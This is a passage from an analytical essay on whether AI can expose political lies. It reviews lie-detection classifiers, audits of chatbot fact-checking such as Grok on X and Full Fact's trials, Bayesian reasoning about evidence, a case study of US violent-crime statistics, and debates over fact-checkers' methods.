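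Combining several detectors could work much better if they made independent mistakes. If five such detectors, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, all flagged the same statement, their combined ratio would be 243, enough to make the accusation right 91% of the time. All five would flag about a quarter of the lies. But detectors that examine the words, voice and face of the same nervous person will tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them would help less.

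The detectors in the review did not perform well on datasets with uneven numbers of lies and truths. When either lies or truths made up 90% of a dataset, the detectors' average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

### How people use an imperfect detector

People might still benefit from a weak detector if they treated its verdicts as hints. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to one. They first asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and offered £2 to those whose lies convinced a later reader. After removing unsuitable answers, they used 1,536 statements to train a classifier based on BERT, an older Google language model.

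The classifier was right 66.86% of the time. It caught 80.78% of the lies but labeled 47% of the true statements as lies. The researchers recruited 2,040 other people as judges. Each read one statement, knowing that half of the statements were lies, and could win £0.50 for a correct verdict. The judges also knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

Judges without the classifier accused only 19% of writers of lying and were right about 46% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. In another group, where every judge saw the classifier's verdict, accusations rose to 30% and accuracy to 56%. These judges accepted 87% of the verdicts that a statement was true but only 40% of the verdicts that it was a lie, so most were still reluctant to accuse someone based on the classifier's verdict.

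Another group could pay £0.05 to see the verdict, and 31% of them did. Those buyers accused 58% of writers and accepted 85% of the classifier's "lie" verdicts. People who chose to pay might already have been more suspicious, so the researchers let another group request the verdict and then withheld it. Those who requested it accused 28% of writers, which suggests that seeing the verdicts, rather than suspicion alone, caused most of the increase. The buyers made so many accusations partly because the classifier called 64% of statements lies, when only half were.

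The buyers were right 58% of the time, but so few people bought the detector's verdict that the whole group's accuracy was only 51%, no better than chance. Offering a detector therefore increased accusations without reliably improving the group's accuracy.

These results come from a test in which half the statements were lies. If only 40 in 1,000 were lies, the same classifier would catch about 32 of them and wrongly flag about 452 honest statements. People who followed 85% of those flags, as the buyers did, would accuse about 27 liars and 384 honest speakers. They might be more careful if they knew how rare lies were, but they could not learn that from the classifier's verdict alone.

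## Checking what people say against the evidence

An AI can also compare what a politician says with the evidence and ignore how he says it. A false figure for burglaries conflicts with the official statistics however sincere he sounds. Human fact-checkers already work this way, but there are few of them. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) draws on a dataset of about 118,000 English-language fact-checks that 39 organisations published between 1995 and 2025. Users of the social network X asked two chatbots for more than 1.5 million fact-checks in eight months of 2025.

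Checking a claim can show that it is false but not that the speaker lied. The prime minister who trusted a faulty burglary figure, for example, said something false without lying. Checking claims still tests much of the inference premise, because an AI that cannot tell whether claims are false will seldom expose lies.

### The steps of an AI fact-check

Suppose a minister says, "Burglary has fallen by a fifth since we took office, because we hired more police," and someone asks a chatbot whether this is true. The chatbot has to split the sentence into parts it can check, search for evidence on each part, decide which sources to trust and combine the results into a verdict. A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong.

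The sentence contains three claims: that burglary fell by a fifth, that police numbers rose, and that the extra police caused the fall. The chatbot can look up figures for burglary and police numbers, but it has to choose the years, the area and the measure. Police records miss unreported burglaries, while a household survey picks up some of them, so the two measures can move in different directions. Checking the claim about the cause requires research into what else might have reduced burglary, such as better locks. A chatbot that stops after confirming the fall in burglary, the easiest claim to check, may call the whole sentence true.

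A user's question can also contain a mistake. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories. The researchers altered one detail in some questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models answered between 88% and 96% of the ordinary questions correctly, but their accuracy on the altered ones ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the altered questions correctly. Grok flagged 59% and still had the highest accuracy, because its searches often turned up the correct facts anyway.

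Search failures caused most of the errors on the ordinary questions. The researchers used three language models to classify all 1,497 wrong answers. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had answered from a source on the same topic that gave different facts. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always extracted the right answer.

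A cleverer AI could avoid some of these errors, for example by noticing that the industry site was not the source in question or by searching again in Hindi. But other errors come from a lack of access, and better reasoning would not let a model read an article that its developer has agreed not to copy. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its articles and has threatened legal action. This is probably why Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of answers, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4.

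Once the chatbot has found some pages, it has to assess which are reliable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Propagandists can also plant such articles for chatbots to find.

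A chatbot may cite sources that do not support its answer. The American research organisation Just Facts examined 419 sources cited by four chatbots and judged only 46% of them valid, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The rest included 104 web pages that did not exist and 77 sources that did not support the claim they were cited for.

A chatbot's choice of sources can also change within weeks. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports an audit by a Princeton research centre about a week after the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Before the vote, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to people seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, a voting-information service that OpenAI had integrated into ChatGPT. Afterwards, none did. The audit measured political slant, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the answers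 became less accurate. But an accuracy test from October may not apply to the ChatGPT that people used in November.

Finally, the chatbot has to give a verdict. If burglary fell by 17% and nobody knows why, the minister's sentence could be half true, mostly true or false, depending on the checker's conventions. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports how well 15 models predicted PolitiFact's labels for more than 6,000 claims. They did poorly without a search engine, and models that reason at length before answering did hardly better. Web search brought only moderate gains, although PolitiFact's own articles were online. Giving the models summaries of those articles more than tripled their average score on a standard measure of classification.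 This again suggests that finding the right evidence is harder for these models than reasoning about it, although the summaries already contained most of the answer.

### Fact-checking on X

X users can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Grok answers publicly, typically within about a minute. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied such requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The paper's newest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests in English, according to Wack and Warren. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok 3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

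On these figures, Grok did about as well as another fact-checker would have. But 188 posts are too few to measure a gap of 1.4 percentage points reliably, and the February 2026 version of the study was less favourable to Grok. In that version, Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 requests and compared ratings on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. The researchers also tested Grok through its application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send questions to a model. The API versions of Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. So the answers people saw on X may have been worse than Grok could have given.

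When Grok and Perplexity both rated a post, they gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false, so at least one was wrong about roughly one in seven posts. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and members of the public had done in earlier research.

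Few of these exchanges amount to public exposure. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. Only 17.8% were requests to verify something, and about three quarters of the users called on Grok just once. Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked.

Wack and Warren studied how often the posts that people doubt are false. They took a 10% sample of the requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", and analysed the requests about 29,294 posts. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Because that figure depends on Grok being right, the researchers also had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is much higher than the 52.6%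 agreement in the earlier study, probably because it leaves out the posts that Grok had rated as mixed and those that Perplexity could not resolve. Two chatbots can also make the same mistake, especially if they read the same web pages.

Professional fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and they mostly choose false ones. In the dataset of 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Researchers who test an AI on such an archive may therefore reward it for being suspicious. A program that never called anything true would rarely contradict the archive, but it would wrongly reject about half the posts that X users ask about, if Grok's verdicts are roughly right.

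X also has a slower system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note only if raters who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Columbia Journalism Review reports that most notes never appear. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's analysis, 3.3% had a visible note, and half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. X began letting AI programs write notes in September 2025. By early January 2026, these programs were writing about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful, according to the news site Indicator.

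Li and Bakker tested their own AI note-writer in *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* (2026). Over three months their program, which could search the web and X and interpret images, wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people rated the notes. People across the political spectrum rated the AI's notes more favourably than the human ones. Notes that appear at different times attract different raters, so Li and Bakker also compared the scores given by people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI's notes still scored higher.

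This is the best evidence so far that an AI can do better than people at part of fact-checking. The raters had no stake in Li and Bakker's program, and the notes concerned real posts that people were arguing about. But they rated helpfulness, and raters may find a well-written note helpful even if it is wrong. The program was also compared with volunteers, while people who expect AI to expose lies have in mind a system that outperforms experts.

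### Audits of chatbots in 2026

Several organisations wrote or collected questions for chatbots in 2026 and graded the answers, and most had something to gain from the results. Full Fact, for example, competes with chatbots for readers and argues that they cannot replace human fact-checkers. In February its reporters began writing a neutral question about each claim they were checking, putting it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article, and judging the answers themselves. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a separate benchmark, for which staff asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They compared the replies with their own reference answers and also scored them for being up to date, consistent, balanced and open about sources and uncertainty.

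NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites. NPR graded the chatbots' answers using NewsGuard's fact-checks. The fairly favourable result is more credible because NewsGuard's business depends on people worrying about falsehoods.

Forum AI is a start-up that evaluates AI models, so it benefits if people distrust developers' own tests. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, said that developers are "grading their own homework". But The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the grader in Forum AI's May study was itself an AI model, which Forum AI had built with advice from foreign-policy experts. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes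 a second study, which Forum AI published just before the midterms.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that researches democracy, had the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven AI tools. Just Facts wrote its own questions and decided the correct answers. Its president, Jim Agresti, said that earlier research had found chatbots biased to the left, and he wanted to know whether they were also wrong.

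| Audit | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, trial | Claims that its reporters were about to fact-check | 39 major errors in five months |
| Full Fact, benchmark | 22 questions, from simple facts to contested civic topics | Accurate on many questions, but sometimes out of date or too general |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods | Chatbots debunked about three quarters |
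| Forum AI, May | More than 3,100 questions about the news | Nearly 36% of election answers contained an error |
| Forum AI, before the midterms | Election questions to eight models | Almost 40% of answers contained an error |
| IFPG, October | Real voters' questions about candidates and voting | 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error |
| Just Facts | 100 policy questions designed to elicit false answers | 73% to 94% correct, depending on the chatbot and the political side of the falsehood |

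### Why the results conflict

Forum AI found at least one error in almost 40% of answers to election questions. IFPG found at least one clear error in 5.1% of answers, or 10.9% when misleading claims are included. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers.

The length of the answers can also greatly affect how many of them contain an error. Suppose each statement a chatbot makes has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The same chatbot would then make an error in 5% of its one-statement answers and at least one error in about 40% of its ten-statement answers.

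Timing also affects how well chatbots check claims. In late October, NewsGuard asked chatbots about a video, probably altered with AI, in which a former student seemed to accuse a Texas Senate candidate of sexual misconduct. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools cited the fact-checkers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok in about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war.

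Chatbots do better on settled matters. The Brennan Center for Justice found that leading chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines even when users insisted on them, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. No chatbot in Full Fact's benchmark repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics tested. A story's age seems to matter less than whether a reliable source has already published the answer. The Stanford HAI test used same-day news, but the best chatbots scored about 95% because every answer was in a BBC article.

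When a chatbot debunks a falsehood, it may be passing on the work of a human fact-checker. Full Fact's trial shows this most directly, because its reporters asked the chatbots again after publishing. Every model that had been wrong about a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window then corrected itself, and in several other cases Grok or Gemini cited Full Fact's article. The corrections were not always reliable. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Passing on corrections is useful, because they can reach people who would never have found them. Mike Caulfield, a digital-literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish. But an AI that exposes lies only after people have done so would not make lying much riskier.

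Many of the errors in Full Fact's trial concerned images and videos. Grok, for example, mistook a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for one of an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv, and a Gemini model described a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts, not the image files. Wack and Warren found that only 5% of the requests Grok answered concerned whether an image or video was genuine, while about 90% concerned a factual claim. The errors in the trial are therefore a poor guide to how chatbots handle a minister's statistics, though they are relevant to how chatbots handle fabricated evidence.

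The choice of questions also affects the results. NPR asked questions that assumed a falsehood, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Google called such questions rare and argued that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Just Facts also tried to elicit falsehoods, but warned that its precise wording might have guided the chatbots to the right answers and that they could do much worse on vaguer questions. For example, it asked what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day", and all four chatbots correctly chose "less than 1%" (Issues & Insights, 2026). A politician who says that millions of children face hunger may mean something broader, and a checker would have to work out what the politician meant before looking for a figure.

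NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which few of the other audits did. It counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. This comparison is more useful than an error rate alone for a voter deciding how to check a claim.

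Developers complain that auditors test the wrong product. Full Fact used APIs, and two of its three Gemini models came from an older generation. Google said that its current website consistently debunked the same claims when retested, but Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online. IFPG found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about voting, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic made a similar complaint about that study, and IFPG's researchers replied that they had compared Claude's API with its website and found similar results.

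Comparisons over time are also difficult. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots spread false claims in 35% of its tests, up from 18% a year before. By January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used only ten false claims, so a change of a few points may reflect the choice of claims more than a change in the chatbots.

### Scoring an AI against experts who disagree

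All of these scores assume that the grader is right. The fact-checkers whom Renault and colleagues hired agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so they cannot all have been right. Suppose each fact-checker answers either true or false, is right with probability *p*, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two fact-checkers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

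For agreement of 59.3%, *p*, the probability that a fact-checker is right, has to be about 0.72. An AI that was right about every post would agree with a fact-checker only when the fact-checker was right, so it would score 72% and appear to be wrong more than a quarter of the time. The majority verdict of three fact-checkers would be right 80% of the time, so using it would raise the AI's score only to 80%.

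In this simplified case, an AI that agreed with the fact-checkers more often than they agreed with one another would have to be more accurate than they were. But real fact-checkers often rely on the same sources and so make the same mistakes. Suppose the statistics office has miscounted burglaries and every fact-checker trusts its figure. An AI that found the error by comparing the figure with insurance claims would disagree with all of them, so it would score lower than an AI that trusted the figure. High agreement could therefore mean that an AI is more accurate than the fact-checkers or that it is good at predicting what they will say. Language models may have been trained on thousands of published fact-checks, which would give them plenty of practice at predicting them.

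Some disagreements are about interpretation. Just Facts marked ChatGPT and Gemini wrong for saying that Vice President JD Vance had called school shootings a "fact of life", because in its view he had applied the phrase to the existence of "psychos" who want to make headlines. Another grader might read his remarks differently and mark the same answers correct. A similar problem arises over statistics in its question about violent crime. A more intelligent AI could explain such a dispute more clearly, but it could not satisfy both graders.

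To find out whether an AI checks claims better than experts do, researchers would need claims whose truth emerged later. For example, they could give the AI and a group of fact-checkers only the evidence available before a statistics office corrected a burglary figure, then score both against the correction. They would have to make sure the AI had not learned the outcome in training. The test would not cover claims that were never settled.

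## Claims that the available evidence cannot settle

Some disputes stay open even after everyone has read all the evidence. Suppose an adviser says that a minister told her to bury an unwelcome report, and the minister denies it. They were alone when they met, and neither took notes. An AI could know every public fact about both people and still be unable to tell which of them is lying.

Evidence cannot help settle a claim if it would be equally probable whether the claim were true or false. Bayes' rule multiplies the claim's odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and here that ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. The ratio depends on how the evidence came about, so a more capable AI cannot change it.

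The minister's denial is very weak evidence that he didn't give the order. Suppose he would deny it 95% of the time if he had given it, and always if he hadn't. His denial then multiplies the odds that he gave it by 0.95. The adviser's accusation is no evidence at all if he has just dismissed her and she would accuse him whether or not he gave the order. But suppose accusing him would end her career, and advisers in her position make such accusations in 20% of the cases where they are true and 2% of the cases where they are false. Her accusation then multiplies the odds by 10. Starting from even odds, the two statements together give odds of 9.5 to 1 that he gave the order, a probability of about 90%.

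Conflicting testimony can therefore carry information, but in this example the information comes from knowing how other advisers behave, which requires someone to have established the truth in their cases. If the right figure were 10% instead of 2%, the probability would be only 66%. A more capable AI might estimate such rates better than people do, but it would still assign the same 90% to every pair of people about whom it had the same information. It would be wrong about one minister in ten without being able to tell which.

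### Why analysis cannot create information

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes the same point about analysis of any kind. It belongs to information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Call the fact in dispute X, the evidence Y and the result of the analysis Z. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the analysis depends on the fact only through the evidence, then

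I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The inequality means that an analysis cannot contain more information about the fact than the evidence it is based on. For example, a street camera may be so blurred that a 3 and an 8 on a number plate produce exactly the same picture. Software can turn the blur into a crisp 8, but it would have drawn the same 8 if the plate had shown a 3. An investigator could use the vehicle register to check which of the two cars belongs to somebody nearby, but the register is further evidence, and the inequality then applies to the picture and the register together. Everything an AI learned in training counts as evidence in the same way.

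The theorem sets a maximum but does not show how close anyone has come to it. People extract only part of what most evidence contains. If the camera recorded two hundred frames, each blurred slightly differently, software that combined them might read a digit that no person could make out in any single frame. Better software would recover more, until it had used all the information in the frames.

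Old records can contain a lot of information that nobody has extracted. The Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii published well over a hundred clinical trials over about twenty years, many of them testing drugs for nausea after surgery. Three doctors pointed out in 2000 that his results were suspiciously regular, but journals kept publishing his work. In 2012 a British anaesthetist, John Carlisle, reanalysed 168 of the trials using only the numbers Fujii had published. Researchers assign patients to groups at random in these trials, so the groups' average ages and weights should differ about as much as chance predicts. Carlisle found patterns in Fujii's averages that chance would almost never produce. Later that year the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists concluded that Fujii had fabricated data in 172 papers.

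Everything Carlisle used to test Fujii's numbers had been in medical libraries for years. An AI could run similar tests on every published trial, company account and expenses claim, and would probably find more frauds. But if Fujii had drawn his numbers from a realistic random distribution, Carlisle's test would have found nothing.

Today's models often fail at an earlier stage because they lack the evidence. In the test that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes, summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best system's score from 0.27 to 0.90 out of 1. For a claim that nobody has investigated, an AI would have to find and interpret the evidence itself, and the evidence might not exist.

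### What would settle different kinds of political statement

| Kind of statement | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded event | "I never met the donor" | Phone data, camera footage, diaries, witnesses |
| Statistic that depends on a definition | "Violent crime is at a 50-year low" | An agreed definition and a good enough count |
| Causal claim about policy | "Burglary fell because we hired more police" | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise |
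| Prediction | "This plan will shorten hospital waiting lists" | The outcome, once it is known |
| Private intention | "I have no plans to raise taxes" | Records of what the speaker said and did in private |
| Value judgement | "This tax is unfair" | No evidence, though it may settle facts on which the judgement rests |

The argument that AI will expose lies works best for claims about recorded events. For causal claims, good records may not be enough. Suppose that every town hired more police in the same year that households bought better locks. Burglary would then fall everywhere whether the police or the locks were responsible, so the figures would be equally probable under either explanation. An analyst might discover that a few towns hired their officers a year late for a reason unrelated to burglary, and compare them with the rest. If no town did, an AI with only the old data could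 not tell which explanation was right, and someone, such as a government, would have to run an experiment.

No one can look up whether a prediction is true when the speaker makes it. Barack Obama promised Americans, "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it." According to IVN's opinion article *How Reliable Are Fact Check Sources*, PolitiFact rated this True in 2008 and named it the Lie of the Year in 2013, after insurers had begun cancelling plans. An AI could have estimated in 2008 how likely people were to lose their plans under such a reform. That estimate would have been more useful than either label, but it would not have shown what Obama expected when he made the promise.

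Fact-checking cannot settle value judgements, but people can still lie about them. A politician who calls a tax unfair to please a crowd, but privately thinks it fair, is lying about his own opinion.

### Was American violent crime at a 50-year low in 2023?

Politicians can find official statistics to support opposite claims, as the 2024 US presidential campaign showed with violent crime. In May Joe Biden said that it was "near a record 50-year low". PolitiFact rated this True in *Joe Biden is correct that violent crime is near a 50-year low* (Jacobson, 2024), because in the FBI's figures only two years since 1972, 2014 and 2019, had a lower rate than 2022. In August Donald Trump said that violent crimes had risen 43% since he left office. PolitiFact rated this Mostly False in *Donald Trump said violent crime spiked 43% under Biden-Harris* (Jacobson, 2024), although a Justice Department survey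 did show a 43% rise between 2020 and 2022.

The FBI's figures cover murders, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults that police forces know about. The survey asks a sample of households about crimes against anyone aged 12 or over, including unreported crimes. It leaves out murder, because interviewers cannot question the victims, and it misses homeless people and prisoners. *Criminal Victimization, 2023* (Tapp and Coen, 2024) reports that police heard about only 45% of the violent incidents that the survey found in 2023.

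| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police figures, per 100,000 people | 368.6 | 389.2 | not comparable | 389.5 | 381.6 |
| Survey, all violent crime, per 1,000 people aged 12 or over | 21.0 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Survey, without simple assault, per 1,000 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

The police figures in the table are the sums of the four offence rates in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), and the survey figures come from Tapp and Coen.

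When the FBI first published its figures for 2023, a politician could reasonably have said that violent crime was at a 50-year low. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Crime in the Nation, 2023* (2024) gave a rate of 363.8 per 100,000 people, which Pluribus News described as virtually identical to the rates in 2014 and 2019, the lowest since 1970. A year later the FBI revised the 2023 rate up to 379.5 (Crime in America, *Crime in the US 2024*) and the number of violent crimes from 1,218,467 to 1,278,301 (Lohr, 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*).

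Much of that increase came from a change in definition. The FBI had begun using a broader definition of rape in its totals for 2013 onwards, according to Mercer County Outlook's *FBI Releases 2024 Reported Crimes in the Nation Statistics* (2025). In *Reviewing the 2023 National Violent Crime Statistics*, Lohr (2024) estimates that this definition adds about 40,000 crimes a year, or two thirds of the difference. The rest presumably reflects late reports and other corrections.

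In the newest figures, 2023 had a higher rate than 2013, 2014, 2018 and 2019. The claim that violent crime was *at* a 50-year low in 2023 is therefore false on the current police figures, although anyone who made it in the autumn of 2024 had good grounds. Biden's "near" is still defensible, since the 2023 rate was less than 4% above that of 2019. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Crime Known to Law Enforcement, 2024* (2026) gives a second official estimate of the 2023 rate, 393.9, based only on police data from the more detailed of the two systems that forces use to report crimes. The FBI first published estimates of this kind for 2021, so they cannot show a 50-year low.

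The survey gives less support to the claim. Its 2023 rate was well above its 2020 and 2021 rates. When simple assault is excluded, as it is in the FBI's figures, the 2023 rate was also above the 2019 rate, though that difference is less certain. Tapp and Coen compare rates only as far back as 1993, so their figures cannot show a 50-year low. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) objected to PolitiFact's rating of Biden because the survey had found less violent crime in many earlier years. Yet Lohr, a statistician who writes about crime data, described the 2023 rates for serious violent crime in both series as close to their record lows. The dispute is partly about how close to a low a rate must be to count as "near" it.

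Trump's figure was accurate for the survey, but it measured the rise from an unusually low point. The pandemic stopped face-to-face interviews for several months in 2020, and Lohr explains that people usually report more crimes in person than by telephone. The figure also covered only the period to 2022, and newer data showed crime falling. But one of PolitiFact's reasons for its rating, the contrast between the survey's rise and a fall of about 4% in the FBI's figures from 2020 to 2022, has since weakened because the police rate hardly changed between those years in the revised figures.

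PolitiFact wrote that the two series had moved apart "for unclear reasons". A better analyst might clarify the reasons by comparing both series with hospital admissions or emergency calls. But only about 55% of the people selected for the survey answered it in 2023, and about 49% in 2024. Lohr quotes the survey's technical documentation on possible bias "that cannot be corrected without knowing the victimizations of the nonrespondents". An AI could estimate the missing answers from those of similar people, but it could not correct the error if nonrespondents differed from respondents in a way that no other record captured.

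The two series agree much better for 2025. The FBI's rate fell to 327.6, the lowest since 1968 according to Asher (2026), in *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables*. *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year*, from CBS News, reports that the preliminary survey results, which exclude simple assault, also fell. The survey still cannot establish a record low, because its questionnaire has changed and Lohr warns that the new rates are not directly comparable with those from 1993 to 2023. But the dispute about the direction of crime, which no analyst could settle for 2022, became much easier to settle once more evidence arrived.

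### The dispute over fact-checkers' methods

Some critics think that fact-checkers routinely give verdicts on questions like these that have no single answer. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) object to several of their practices, including rating a sentence that contains several facts as if it were one fact and rating predictions before the events have happened. They think these practices rest on an assumption that facts are unambiguous, so that people cannot genuinely disagree about them. A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician's different reading of the facts as a lie to some degree.

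Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had generalised too far and had not measured how common the faults were. She presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another, and argued that they have an important role as long as politicians deceive unambiguously. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that consistency does not prove accuracy, because fact-checkers with the same political bias would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or causes.

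Later comparisons suggest that agreement between fact-checkers depends heavily on the claim. In 2018 Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of The Washington Post's fact-checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between. In 2023 Sian Lee and colleagues matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and found only one conflicting verdict after allowing for small differences in the ratings. The fact-checkers whom Renault and colleagues hired to rate posts on X agreed only 59.3% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that two organisations tend to check the same claim when it is widespread and plainly false, while X users ask about a wider range of claims.

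Uscinski attributes agreement among fact-checkers to shared political bias. This explanation is weak for claims about recorded events, because anyone can compare the verdict with the record, but much stronger for predictions and claims about causes. It would be easier for an AI than for a newspaper to avoid the practices that he and Butler criticise. An AI could rate each part of a sentence separately, give a probability for a prediction, and report that violent crime was near a low on one measure and well above it on another. It would then call fewer statements false, which might disappoint people who hope for an AI that exposes politicians.

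### Proving what the speaker believed

Proving that a false statement was a lie also requires evidence about the speaker's mind, and such evidence can be weaker than it looks. Suppose a minister gives parliament an outdated burglary figure the day after a briefing with the correct one reached his office. He reads half of his briefings. He would use the old figure 90% of the time if he hadn't read this one, and 20% of the time if he had. In 100 such situations, he would use the old figure 45 times in ignorance and 10 times knowingly. The probability that he lied is therefore 10 in 55, or about 18%.

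The briefing is weaker evidence of a lie than it seems, because a fairly honest man who uses a false figure has probably not seen the correction. An email in which he discusses the new figure would remove most of the doubt, and an email telling a colleague that he will use the old figure anyway would remove nearly all of it.

Internal documents can supply such evidence, but a document most directly shows what its author thought. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson's, told Congress under oath that they believed it was not. The memo does not show what these executives believed in 1994. The Justice Department investigated them but never charged them with perjury.

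Speakers' own private statements are stronger evidence. After the 2020 American presidential election, Fox News broadcast claims that voting machines made by Dominion had helped rig it. Dominion sued for defamation, and American law required it to prove that Fox knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. In 2023 the judge ruled before the trial that the claims were false, but left Fox's state of mind to a jury. By then Dominion had obtained private messages in which Fox hosts and executives dismissed the claims. Fox settled for $787.5 million before the jury heard the case.

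An AI could search such messages far faster than lawyers can, but it would need access to them. Dominion got access only because it sued. Speakers can also destroy records or avoid creating them.

Public behaviour sometimes shows that a speaker knows his claim has been disputed. If a politician keeps repeating a figure after the statistics office has corrected it and an interviewer has read him the correction on air, he can no longer claim not to have heard it. An AI that tracked every speech and every correction could easily find such cases without private records. The politician could still say that he doesn't believe the statistics office. If he would say so whether or not he meant it, his reply is no evidence of what he believes.

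## When a verdict can itself be checked

Suppose an AI correctly announces that a minister lied. People who could not have worked this out themselves still need a reason to believe it. The AI's intelligence is not enough, because an equally intelligent system that had made a mistake might sound just as convincing. People need a way to confirm the verdict that takes less skill or effort than reaching it did. The easier it is to confirm an answer compared with finding it, the more verifiable the answer is.

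### How much work a check takes

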